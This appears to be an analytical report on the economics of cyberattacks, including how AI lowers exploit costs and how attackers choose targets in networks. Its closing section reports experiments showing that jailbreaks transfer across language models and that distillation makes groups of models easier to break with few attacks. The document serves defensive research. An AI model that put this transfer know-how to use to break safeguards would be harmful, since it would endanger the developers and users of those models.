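Criminals attacked Macs before they had 16.7% of the market. In April 2012, a trojan called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, when Macs made up about 11% of computers, according to Rik Farrow's column *Musings* (2012) in the magazine ;login:. In an article that MacSurfer carried that month, O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software having become more effective than he had assumed. In a March 2012 test, the weakest product detected 93.1% of malware samples and the best 99.7%. In the article, putting 93% into the formula gave a market share of 6.5%, which Macs had passed years earlier.

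With that adjustment the model is hard to refute. The test results give thresholds from 0.3% to about 6.5%, and the original assumption gives 16.7%. Estimates of the Mac's share also varied. Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation* put it at just over 5% worldwide in 2011, which is below even the revised threshold. O'Donnell's d also refers to new variants, which antivirus software may catch less often than the samples in a test collection.

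The model also predicts a sudden switch, whereas attacks on Macs built up over several years. The MacSurfer article cites figures from the antivirus company Kaspersky, in which Apple malware rose from practically nothing in 2003 to around 250 instances in April 2012. Securelist dates the first aggressive wave of fake antivirus programs for Macs to the spring of 2011. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* describes a construction kit for Mac trojans that researchers called the first of its kind. *Bad guys are targeting Apple computers more than ever before* (Vanian, 2015) reports a security firm's finding that Macs had faced more malware in 2015 than in the previous five years combined. These reports support the general direction of the prediction, but they count malicious programs rather than attempted attacks on the average Mac.

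Other things changed besides market share. Apple left the flaw that Flashback used unpatched for 48 days after Oracle had released a fix for it, so p was unusually high on Macs for a while. According to an expert in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, Macs and Windows PCs took about the same effort to break into, but criminals could buy ready-made malware only for Windows, so anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build the tools. The construction kit that Computerwoche described would have reduced that work.

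A more basic problem is that attackers in O'Donnell's model have to choose one platform. Under his assumptions, if there were 100,000 computers worth $10 each, attacking a rival with an 11% share would bring in $110,000, compared with $178,000 for the dominant platform. An exploit that cost $50,000 would still be profitable against the rival, so an attacker with enough time and people will attack both. A small market share therefore protects a platform only while attackers are busy elsewhere or the exploit costs more than it would bring in.

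### Why most weak systems escape attack

If attackers used every profitable weakness they could reach, most internet users would be in trouble. Florêncio and Herley cite a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% have an account hijacked in a year. To explain the difference, they write the attacker's expected gain from one type of attack as

gain = (1 − b) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N).

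Here pᵢ is the probability that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker then gains, and C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. The term b is the probability that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud after the user has fallen for it. A model provider that detects and cancels stolen access keys raises b for all its customers at once.

A mass attacker cannot afford to look for the weakest point of each of a million people, as an attacker robbing one particular person would. The attack has to earn enough on average to cover the cost of every attempt, including the failures. If enough users are careful, the attack becomes unprofitable, and even careless users are safe from it.

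Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do so, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million users. If the method is that simple, others will try it too, and 100 attackers who use it will all reach the same account. The average return per attacker for each user targeted is then one 100-millionth of the money in that account. The percentages are invented, so the example shows how a weakness can go unused, but not how often this happens.

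When attackers compete, users who are certain to fall for an attack are the least valuable to each attacker, because every other attacker succeeds against them too. The paper *Small World* shows that several attackers together always extract less than one could alone, and that this gap widens as victims become rarer. As the installed base of easy targets grows, each owner may therefore face many more attempts, even though each attacker earns little.

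Florêncio and Herley argue that how common a security practice is matters at least as much as how weak it is, so people can be careless without much harm as long as they are careless in different ways. An unusual mistake in one company's assistant may never be worth the effort of exploiting. If a popular framework has the same mistake in its default settings, the resulting monoculture can make the mistake common enough to be worth exploiting.

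This protection fails when attackers can cheaply find out which systems are vulnerable. Suppose 2% of 100,000 systems have a certain flaw, a compromise is worth $10, and each attempt costs $0.50. Attacking all 100,000 costs $50,000 and brings in $20,000. But if a scan that costs $0.01 per system shows which ones have the flaw, the attacker spends $1,000 on scanning and $1,000 on attempts, and has $18,000 left to pay for the exploit. An inference server that reveals its software version to anyone who connects makes such a scan easy. But an attacker may have to try a prompt injection to find out whether it works.

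*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many users they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each user. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth more than average and whom they can recognise in advance. Such victims are rare where value is very concentrated; for example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

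For the agents described earlier, this means that an attacker who can tell which 100 of the 100,000 have access to $5,000 could profitably spend up to about $1,000 on each of them, at a success rate of 20%, but at most $1 on any other agent. The software's popularity hardly affects this calculation, because an agent with valuable permissions is worth attacking individually even if nobody else runs the same program. Models based on installed base describe mass attacks and don't cover such targeted ones. They also don't cover espionage, revenge or attacks for fame, which Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude.

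### Why attackers keep using old exploits

An attacker who already has an exploit must decide when to pay for another. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams assume that an exploit loses value over time as users install patches and security products learn to recognise it. In their model, a mass attacker replaces an exploit only when the expected improvement is worth the cost. They predict that such attackers will use perhaps one vulnerability per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and add new ones slowly.

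A simplified calculation shows how the installed base affects the timing. Suppose a new exploit reaches a fraction θ of N systems, and that the number still open to the old one falls at a rate λ. After a time t, switching brings in an extra θNv(1 − e^(−λt)), so it pays to switch when

t > −ln(1 − F/(θNv)) / λ.

With θ at 20%, v at $10, F at $50,000 and half of all systems patched each year, an attacker replaces the exploit after about five months with 100,000 systems and after about two years and seven months with 30,000. With 20,000 systems, a new exploit never pays. Larger platforms thus attract new exploits more often. Slower patching makes new exploits less frequent, because the old ones keep working.

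Allodi and colleagues tested their predictions on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers. They compared pairs of attacks on the same computer and the same software. The second attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the original one only after more than two years, and the attackers' methods took three to four years to change completely. Allodi and colleagues concluded that fixed costs are significant for mass attackers. But Symantec's software can record only the attacks it recognises, so the data may miss some new exploits and make attackers look slower to change than they are.

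The same reasoning suggests that criminals who attack in bulk may have little interest in even a serious flaw in a widely used AI library, as long as older exploits for ordinary software still reach enough victims. This protects AI systems only until the expected return from attacking them is high enough to justify learning a new attack.

### Defence also benefits from scale

Finding and fixing a flaw is a fixed cost too, and one patch can serve every copy. Popular software gives researchers more reason to look for bugs and can bring in more money to pay them. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewards for reporting vulnerabilities tended to reduce exploitation attempts. Another study they cite found that early disclosure had no effect on the volume of attacks, so more reports do not necessarily reduce attempts.

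*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a theoretical result by Garfinkel and Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more. An increase helps the attacker when spending is low, because the attacker will probably find flaws that the defender has missed, but it helps the defender when spending is high, because a program that does not change has a limited number of flaws and a thorough search can find them all. AI frameworks change quickly and keep gaining new flaws, so the result is less reassuring for their defenders than for defenders of stable software.

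A mass attacker's income stays the same as the installed base grows only if p falls in proportion to the rise in N. A platform that grows from 20,000 systems to 100,000 would have to reduce the success rate from 20% to 4%. Suppose it manages only 8%. The next table shows the expected number of compromises among 100,000 systems at different exploit costs, again with $10 per compromise and no marginal cost.

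| Cost of an exploit | Five separate platforms, 20% success | One platform, 20% success | One platform with better defence, 8% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| $250,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Users are safer on the large, better-defended platform when exploits cost $20,000, but safer on the small ones when exploits cost $50,000, because nobody then attacks the small ones. Evidence that popular software has fewer usable flaws is therefore not enough to show that its users are compromised less often. That also depends on how the cost of an exploit compares with what attackers would earn from the smaller platforms.

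Popular software may also lack a security budget. Many AI libraries are free, so a maintainer can gain a million users without earning anything from them. Operators of installed software also have to apply the fixes themselves, and Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Scale probably helps defence most for hosted models, whose providers collect fees from all users and apply the fixes for them.

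### AI makes smaller platforms worth attacking

According to Murphy and Stone, a shortage of skilled attackers has protected many poorly defended companies. Most stages of an attack needed skilled people, and there were far fewer of them than vulnerable companies. They cite an estimate that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. A company could therefore neglect security and reasonably expect nobody to bother attacking it. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will end this protection by reducing the cost of each attack and helping attackers develop exploits sooner.

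Cheaper exploits make smaller platforms worth attacking. If an attacker succeeds against 20% of systems and earns $10 per compromise, an exploit that costs $50,000 is profitable only on a platform with more than 25,000 systems. If AI reduces the cost to $5,000, the threshold falls to 2,500 systems, and at $500 it falls to 250. Splitting 100,000 systems equally among five platforms would therefore deter the attacker at $50,000, but not at either lower cost. At $500, it would take more than 400 equal platforms. Cheaper exploits thus weaken the economic case for splitting the market, although a split still limits how many systems one flaw affects.

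Lower marginal costs matter even for very large platforms. If each attempt takes $3 worth of human attention and returns $2 on average, the attack loses money at any scale. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to $0.50, the attack becomes profitable once there are enough systems to cover the fixed cost. Attacks that used to require effort for each target, such as persuading individual victims or exploring an unfamiliar network, could become scalable in Herley's sense, and attackers could start to give individual attention to people who were never worth it before.

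How quickly attackers develop an exploit also affects their success rate. If operators patch a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each day, and half are patched within 30 days, an exploit that is ready after 30 days reaches half of the systems, while one that is ready after three days reaches 93%. Murphy and Stone conclude that poorly defended companies will have to patch faster than today's best defenders do. Automation could also change attackers' legal risk, because investigators often identify them by human habits that show in their work, and automation might remove some of those traces. Murphy and Stone count the threat of prosecution among the deterrents to attack, while Florêncio and Herley treat it as negligible.

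Murphy and Stone argue from incentives and do not measure how much attack rates have risen. Defenders can use the same tools. Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before release. But they expect many companies to invest in defense only after suffering serious damage.

In the profit equation, the break-even platform size with no marginal cost is F/(pv). If AI divides the cost of an exploit by ten, defenders therefore have to divide the success rate by ten to keep the same platforms unprofitable. For a platform of 20,000 systems and an exploit that costs $5,000, they have to get the success rate below 2.5%.

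In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier is cautiously optimistic that defenders of new software can improve this much. Once they fix a flaw, it is gone for good, and they can share the cost of finding flaws by sharing what they find. He is less confident about older software, because patches need broader testing than exploits do and never reach many devices. He also notes that AI systems still write insecure code, citing the OpenClaw agent as an example.

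Schneier expects AI to produce much more custom software for one person or organisation. Each such program has an installed base of one, and outsiders usually cannot see its code, so a mass attacker has very little to gain from it. That changes if people upload these programs to shared tool libraries, where attackers can study them. It would also change if thousands of users asked the same model for similar programs and it made the same mistake in each.

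## Where strategic attackers depart from random spread

Once a strategic attacker has decided that an attack is worthwhile, they use expected gain to choose where to begin, how far to go and how to adapt when defenders respond. In the epidemic models, chance contact determines where an attack begins, and the other two choices do not arise. The same population can therefore suffer very different losses from strategic and random attacks.

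### Three platforms, two kinds of attack

Suppose three platforms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of all systems, and an infection reaches every system on the platform where it starts but none on the others. If it starts from a randomly chosen system, it reaches on average

0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 38%

of the population, which is the sum of the squared shares. An attacker who chooses the platform reaches 50% with one exploit and 80% with two. Two random starts would reach only 60% on average, even with the right exploit each time, because both may fall on the same platform.

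A strategic attacker has an advantage over random spread only when platforms have unequal shares. With three equal platforms, both random and strategic attacks reach a third of the systems. If one platform has 50% and fifty others have 1% each, an attack that starts on a random system reaches 25.5% on average, but an attacker who targets the largest platform reaches 50%. Variety among the smaller platforms therefore reduces random spread but doesn't protect users of the largest one. A cap on the largest share, such as the 50% that Geer and colleagues proposed, limits how far a single exploit can reach in both random and strategic attacks.

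A smaller platform can be a better target than the largest one if its defences are weaker, as in O'Donnell's model of attacks on Macs.

### Attacks on well-connected systems

An attacker can also choose targets by their position in the network. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared random failures with attacks that remove the best-connected nodes first. They simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other kind, called scale-free, grew one node at a time, and new nodes tended to link to those that already had many links, so a few became hubs. As they removed nodes, they measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes and the size of the largest connected group.

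In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the nodes did not change the average path length, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the even network, the order of removal made little difference. A map of 6,209 networks that make up the internet behaved like the scale-free model. It withstood the random loss of 2.5% of its nodes, but losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length, and losing about the best-connected 3% broke the map into disconnected pieces.

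One of the reported contrasts is doubtful. The preprint has the even network breaking up after 28% of its nodes are gone, whether they fail at random or under attack. By the standard theory, such a network holds together as long as the surviving nodes have more than one link to other survivors on average. They start with four, so random removal has to reach 75%. Removing nodes in order of their original number of links breaks the network at about 36%. Choosing targets thus helps an attacker in even networks too, though less than in scale-free ones, which broke up at 18% in the simulations. (Nature printed a correction to the published article in 2001, according to the references of *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*.)

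*Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) says that experts know of several caveats to the famous result, but that these have received much less attention than the result itself. Later theory also covers clustered networks and failures that cascade between nodes, both of which the original simulations left out.

The simulated attacker destroys hubs to cut a network apart, whereas someone who wants an infection to spread between AI systems needs the hubs to keep working. Hubs are valuable to both because they reach so much of the network. In an illustration by Albert and colleagues with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes reached more than 60% of the scale-free network but only 27% of the network with evenly distributed links.

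Starting at a hub mainly removes the risk that the attack dies out early. In the earlier population, 99% of agents have 5 contacts and 1% have 105. If each contact of the first victim has a 90% chance of leading nowhere, an outbreak fails with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, when it starts from an ordinary agent, and 0.9^105, or about 1 in 64,000, when it starts from a hub. Once an outbreak is well established, it reaches about the same share of the population wherever it started. The attacker still has to know which agents are hubs and be able to get into one, and the owners of hubs may have protected them better than other agents.

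### Why random attacks lead to too little protection

So far protection has been fixed, but owners also choose how much to buy. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) analysed this choice as a game in *Network security and contagion*. Each owner i picks a level of protection qᵢ, the probability that its system is immune. Each further increase in protection costs more than the last. The attacker then strikes one system, and the infection spreads along every link, stopping only at systems that are immune.

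In the random version of the game, the first target does not depend on how well systems are protected. Owner i's risk of infection is (1 − qᵢ) × rᵢ, where rᵢ is the probability that the infection reaches system i, which i's own protection does not affect. If escaping infection is worth 1, the owner buys protection until its marginal cost reaches rᵢ. But a system that is immune also shields the systems behind it, and its owner has no reason to count that benefit. In a network where all positions are alike and all owners face the same costs, everyone therefore buys too little protection.

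When three systems are connected in a row with no protection, an attack on any of them infects all three. Making an end system immune cuts the average number of infections from 3 to 4/3. Making the middle one immune instead cuts it to 2/3, because an infection can no longer cross from one end to the other. Immunity therefore prevents an average of 5/3 infections at an end and 7/3 in the middle, but each owner counts only the one infection it avoids itself. When protection is expensive and everyone buys little, the three owners buy nearly equal amounts, although the group would do best if the middle owner bought the most. An AI gateway that passes text between many agents is in this middle position.

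In irregular networks, the result can differ for individual owners. The 2013 version of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper gives examples in which some owners buy too much protection because their neighbours buy too little.

### How one owner's protection diverts the attacker

A strategic attacker compares how well targets are protected before choosing one. Suppose companies A and B each run an assistant and would each lose $100,000 from a compromise. The attacker makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability 50%, or 30% against a company that has paid $18,000 for a security upgrade. A random attacker chooses the target by coin toss, while a strategic attacker picks the less protected company and tosses a coin only if the two are equally protected. The table gives the average cost to each company, including the upgrade.

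| Who upgrades | Random attacker: A | Random attacker: B | Random attacker: total | Strategic attacker: A | Strategic attacker: B | Strategic attacker: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Only A | $33,000 | $25,000 | $58,000 | $18,000 | $50,000 | $68,000 |
| Both | $33,000 | $33,000 | $66,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 | $66,000 |

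Against the random attacker, the upgrade saves a company $10,000 and costs $18,000, so neither buys it. Against the strategic attacker, A gains by upgrading because the attempt goes to B instead, but the expected number of compromises stays at 0.5. B's expected loss doubles to $50,000, so B upgrades as well. Each company then pays $33,000 instead of the $25,000 it would have paid if neither had upgraded, but neither can safely drop the upgrade alone.

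If the two companies are connected, an attacker who gets into one can try the other with the same chances of success. With no upgrades, each company expects to lose $37,500. Against the random attacker, A's upgrade would save A $15,000 and B $5,000. The combined saving exceeds the cost of the upgrade, but A's own saving does not, so A would not buy it alone. Against the strategic attacker, both companies still upgrade, and their losses and upgrade costs total $75,000, the same as with no upgrades. Because the companies are connected, each upgrade also helps protect the other company, and this benefit offsets the waste.

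This agrees with the general result in *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019), which models users who pass pieces of sensitive information to their contacts. In the model, random attacks always lead to too little protection. Strategic attacks lead to too much protection when users share little, and too little when sharing becomes more likely.

Acemoglu and colleagues gave an example in which two linked owners overprotect. Each chooses a 66% probability of immunity when 63% would be best for the pair. The gap is small because the attacker in their model faces a penalty that grows with the precision of its aim. If the penalty is large enough, attacks become nearly random and the owners underprotect again. If there is no penalty, two unconnected owners have no stable levels of protection, since each wants to be slightly safer than the other.

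Diversion therefore depends on what attackers can see, so it is more likely among inference servers, whose versions a scan can reveal, than among assistants open to prompt injection. It also requires attackers to have limited time or money. In the example, the attacker can make only one attempt. If attempts take almost no time or money, the attacker tries both companies, and A's upgrade protects A without making B worse off. Faster, cheaper automated attacks would thus reduce diversion while increasing total attack volume.

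### Defending the centre

A defender who controls the whole network can benefit from hubs, which look like a weakness in the work of Albert and colleagues. *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) studies a game between a designer and an adversary. The designer first chooses the links and divides a fixed amount of defence among the nodes. The adversary sees the result, decides where to attack, and after a success chooses where the attack goes next. In a wide variety of circumstances, the designer does best with a star, in which every other node connects only to the centre, and puts all the defence at the centre.

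Goyal and Vigier model each fight between attacker and defender as a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it commits compared with the other. In the simplest form, one unit of attack beats d units of defence with probability 1/(1 + d). For example, a star network might have ten systems and nine units of defence, with control of the centre giving access to every system. If all nine units are at the centre, the attacker takes an undefended outer system for certain and then has a 10% chance of taking the centre, so an average of 1.9 systems are compromised. If each system has 0.9 units, an attack on the centre succeeds 53% of the time, and the average is 5.3.

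In the star, the outer systems are lost one at a time, but there is still a 10% chance of losing all ten together. Goyal and Vigier also found that several hubs, or separate networks, can be better, depending on how attack and defence compare, how much the designer values connections, and what resources each side has.

The company behind a hosted model or a skill marketplace resembles this designer because it can spend heavily on defending its own centre. A free gateway library has no such designer. Each of the thousands of companies that use it pays to defend its own systems and has little reason to pay to defend the library, even if that would protect them all better.

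### When a second platform is worth its cost

A company can also choose how many products to run. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, modelled a firm that divides N systems between two software products. Let r₁ be the yearly number of attacks that work on the first product and r₂ the number that work on the second. Some attacks, r₁₂ of them, work on both and appear in each count. If a share y of the systems runs the first product and an attack disables each exposed system with probability π, the expected number of failures per year is

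Nπ × [y(r₁ − r₁₂) + (1 − y)(r₂ − r₁₂) + r₁₂] = Nπ × [y·r₁ + (1 − y)·r₂].

Attacks that work on both products don't affect the comparison between using one product and splitting the systems across two. When both products suffer equally many attacks, splitting the systems does not change the expected number of failures.

Software diversification changes how many systems fail together, which matters because repairs take time. Chen and colleagues used a queuing model, in which disabled systems wait their turn for repair. Suppose a firm has 100 systems and one technician who restores one per hour, and that each product suffers one attack a year, which disables every system running it. With a single product, 100 systems fail at once, and their waiting times add up to 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 hours. With two products, 50 systems fail on each of two occasions, so the same number of failures causes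 2,550 hours of downtime, about half as much. A working-paper version, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, therefore argues that diversification should appeal even to firms that care only about average losses.

A second platform saves less when some attacks work on both products. If a fraction s of the attacks on each product also works on the other, the saving is 2,500 × (1 − s) hours a year, or $25,000 × (1 − s) at $10 an hour. A second platform that costs an extra $15,000 a year to run is worth having only if s is below 40%. The cost also exceeds the benefit when attacks are rare or repairs are fast. For a firm choosing a second language model as a backup, s depends on how often attacks transfer between it and the main model.

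Practitioners doubted that the savings would cover the cost. eWeek quoted John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying "the cost of ownership skyrockets because of diversity". A security executive at a financial institution told the magazine that he could not spend his whole budget on diversifying and have nothing left to secure the platforms. If adding a second platform leaves both poorly defended, π rises and may cancel the reduction in downtime.

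A second product can reduce downtime even if it is less safe than the first. In the example with no shared attacks, downtime falls even if the second product suffers almost three times as many attacks as the first. In a message to a security mailing list, Geer (2005) highlighted a workshop paper with the same conclusion and said he had already made the point.

If the second product is attacked less than about a third as often as the first, the firm does even better by moving all its systems to it. Chen and colleagues tie attack rates to market shares, which one firm's move hardly changes. But if many firms moved, attackers would have reason to follow them. Each firm would prefer to run a product the others do not, but support and compatibility give them all reason to choose the same one. A column in Communications of the ACM called this a "tragedy of the (security) commons", in which the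 internet as a whole would gain from diversity but individuals have incentives for monoculture.

### Waiting, hiding, going upstream and switching

Random-spread models also leave out the attacker's choice of when and how widely to attack. An attacker with a working exploit may prefer to wait. If the installed base grows by 10% a month and there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else finds and fixes the flaw, a month's delay multiplies the expected return by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045. If growth slows to 5%, the multiplier drops to 0.9975, so waiting slightly lowers the expected return. A quiet period during rapid deployment is therefore weak evidence of safety. The calculation leaves out rivals who may use the same flaw first and frequent replacement of models or libraries, both of which would make waiting riskier.

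An attacker may stop compromising systems well before running out of vulnerable ones. Suppose a routine update has a 1% chance each day of ending the attack. Discovery can also end it, and because owners share what they notice, the daily chance of discovery rises with the square of the number of systems compromised, reaching 4% at 1,000 systems. An attacker who holds 1,000 systems keeps them for 20 days on average, which gives 20,000 system-days of use. One who stops at 500 keeps them for 50 days on average and gets 25,000. In this case the best number to hold is 500, whether 5,000 systems are vulnerable or five million. This result depends on the assumption that discovery rises with the square. If it rose only in proportion to the number compromised, taking more systems would always give more system-days.

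An attacker can also target a supplier. Imagine that 20,000 companies use one library and that a direct attack on any of them succeeds 20% of the time. Attacking them all takes 20,000 attempts and compromises about 4,000 companies, with a standard deviation of 57 if the successes are independent. A single attempt on the library's publisher, with a 20% chance of reaching every user, also compromises 4,000 companies on average, but the actual result is either none or all 20,000. The attack volume falls by a factor of 20,000, while the possible loss is five times the average. In *A Fragility Metric for Software Diversity*, Mansourzadeh, Somayaji and Jaskolka (2024) propose a measure of this exposure called population fragility, which captures how much damage vulnerable components could do to a whole population, including through other components that contain them.

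After a patch, a strategic attacker can switch to another target. In the 50/30/20 population, an attacker who has exploits for the two largest platforms but can use only one at a time will switch to the second once more than 40% of the systems on the largest have the patch. Sometimes the same flaw is still unpatched in another product. *The Attack of the Clones*, which used five years of data from 8.4 million computers, examined 80 vulnerabilities in code that two applications shared. Patches for the two applications came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days, and many computers had the fix in only one of them. These gaps give attackers an opportunity to switch, but the findings don't show how often they take it. Allodi and colleagues found that attackers replace exploits slowly, which suggests that mass attackers often keep using the ones they have.

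### Predictions that incident data can test

An attack can combine strategic targeting with random spread. Someone may choose the first victim carefully and then release a worm that finds the rest by chance, so the two models may fit different stages of one incident. Some of the signs used to tell the patterns apart are also ambiguous. Many separate attackers who adopt a published exploit one after another can produce an S-shaped curve without contagion, and victims who run popular software may be more likely to report an attack.

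The clearest way to tell strategic attackers from random spread is to look at how attempts change after a patch. A scanning worm probes all platforms alike, so patching against it reduces attempts on all of them. If a strategic attacker is moving between targets, attempts fall on the patched platform and rise on others. Checking this requires counts of all attempts, not just successful break-ins, on several platforms before and after the patch.

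| Observation | Random spread | Strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First victims | Set by chance, with common platforms and well-connected systems appearing more often | Valuable, weakly defended or well-connected systems, or a supplier |
| Growth curve | S-shaped, with steady doubling until clean targets run out | Sudden jumps when a campaign starts, then possibly a plateau with many vulnerable systems untouched |
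| Effect of market share | Speed or reach rises smoothly with share | Little interest below the break-even size, then a jump; smaller platforms become targets when the leader gets harder to attack |
| Response to patching | Attempts fall on every platform | Attempts fall on the patched platform and rise on others, or return with a new exploit |
| When the attack stops | When R0 falls below 1 and the infection dies out, or when no clean targets remain | When the expected gain falls below the cost, the attacker has what they wanted, or defenders shut them out; it may resume later |

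## Experiments on whether one attack works on many models

The epidemic and economic models both depend on transfer, where an attack made for one AI model also works on another. Researchers measure transfer by running the same attacks against many AI models. Some use prompt injections, and others use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

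According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, researchers had seen attacks transfer between image classifiers by 2014, and Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks could also transfer between safety-trained language models. Developers have since replaced those language models, so newer experiments are a better guide to current systems.

### Why products from different companies can share weaknesses

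Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems from different companies may have in common. Their developers may have trained them on the same public text and code, started from the same base model, used similar data for safety training, or connected them to the same tools. Developers of open models also often train them on the outputs of the same few leading models, a practice called distillation, so otherwise unrelated products may inherit the same weaknesses. Ghanem argues that buyers should measure whether two models fail together, because coming from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

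Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a model's training data and its individual training run each affect which jailbreaks work on it. They started with three separately trained models for each of 25 collections of training data. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models with a billion parameters each, which is tiny by commercial standards. The team ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and calculated how closely each pair of models matched in which prompts worked.

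| What two models share, besides safety training | Correlation between the prompts that work | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Retraining a model on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked, and changing the data too made little further difference. The data had more effect on how often jailbreaks worked overall, explaining about half of the variation in that rate, though with a wide margin of error.

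Separate training runs often change which attack works best, but they do little to stop an attacker who only needs one that works well. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for a separately trained model in only 27% of pairs. But the most effective tenth of prompts still worked more than 90% as often on a model trained separately on different data. If an attack spread at 92% of its normal rate on other variants, dividing a population into four variants would lower R0 by only about 6%.

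All 150 models had the same architecture, and in the main experiment they had the same safety training, so the results don't show how much diversity in either would help. The near-perfect agreement between models from the same run probably overstates how similar real descendants of a base model are. Companies that adapt the same base model usually train it on different examples, whereas these models differed only in the order of the examples.

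### How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

Correlations describe pairs of models, but an attacker may want to break a whole group with as few attacks as possible. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues developed a measure for this in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. For a pool of M models and a given input, such as one harmful request, let k be the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break at least a chosen share of the pool. Systemic adversarial robustness is then

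SAR = k / M.

A low value means a few attacks are enough. If no set of attacks can break the chosen share, SAR is set to 1.

Suppose a pool contains six models, A to F, and three attacks are possible. Attack 1 breaks A, B and C; attack 2 breaks D, E and F; attack 3 breaks A, B, D and E. Attacks 1 and 2 together break all six models, so SAR for the whole pool is 2/6, or 0.33. If the attacker needs to break only two thirds of the models, attack 3 is enough and SAR is 1/6, or 0.17. If each model in another pool needed its own attack, SAR for that whole pool would be 1. An attacker can break every model in both pools, so testing each model alone would show no difference between the pools.

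Finding the smallest set of attacks is known as the set-cover problem, and no efficient exact method for it is known. The team therefore used a greedy search, which looks for the attack that breaks the most models, removes those models, and repeats the search on the rest. In the example, this search picks attack 3 first and then needs both other attacks to break C and F, so it uses three attacks where two would do. The real search also has to discover the attacks as it goes and may miss good ones. Its result is an upper bound on k. If each search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible attack would break, the greedy count is at most

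1 + (ln τ)/α

times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models that have to be broken. For six models and a perfect search, that is a factor of 2.8. Nobody can observe α in practice, so the actual error is unknown.

#### Tests on image classifiers

The team first tried the measure on small classifiers that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They built three pools of 20 classifiers. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting values. Those in the next pool also differed in training data and settings, and those in the most diverse pool differed in architecture as well. An attack slightly changed an image's pixels and counted as successful if the classifier changed its answer. The most diverse pool had a clearly higher SAR than the other two. Some of that advantage may come from better individual models, which averaged 99.2%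 accuracy, compared with 98.0% in the least diverse pool.

In a second test, they trained 20 diverse classifiers on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the classifiers were hardly any easier to break individually. This is good evidence that a shared teacher can create shared weaknesses, at least in small image classifiers.

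#### Tests on language models

The team tested two pools of language models before and after distillation. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The team trained the models on reasoning text, first from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude. The table gives average results over 100 harmful requests.

| Pool | Stage | Attacks needed to break every model | Attacks needed to break half |
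|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | Original | 3.258 | 1.22 |
| Six models | After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 1.21 |
| Six models | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude | 1.728 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | Original | 5.408 | 2.04 |
| Eight models | After DeepSeek-R1 | 4.072 | 1.49 |
| Eight models | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude | 3.824 | 1.40 |

After distillation, the number of attacks needed to break every model fell by 47% in the smaller pool and 29% in the larger one. Most of the drop came from the Claude text in the smaller pool and from the DeepSeek text in the larger one, so neither teacher consistently led to a larger drop. If each attack cost $50,000 to develop, breaking all eight models would have cost about $270,000 before distillation and $191,000 after.

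In a third pool of models, ten small ones trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, shared weakness grew faster than individual weakness. SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that the average model withstood, fell by 5.3%. SAR also began to fall significantly earlier in training.

Part of that difference may come from how SAR is calculated. With ten models, 85% coverage requires breaking nine. Suppose one attack breaks eight of them and the other two resist every attack. SAR is then 1, because no set of attacks can break nine. If one of those two becomes vulnerable to a separate attack, SAR falls by 80%, to 0.2, even though no other model shares the new weakness. Individual robustness only halves, from 20% to 10%.

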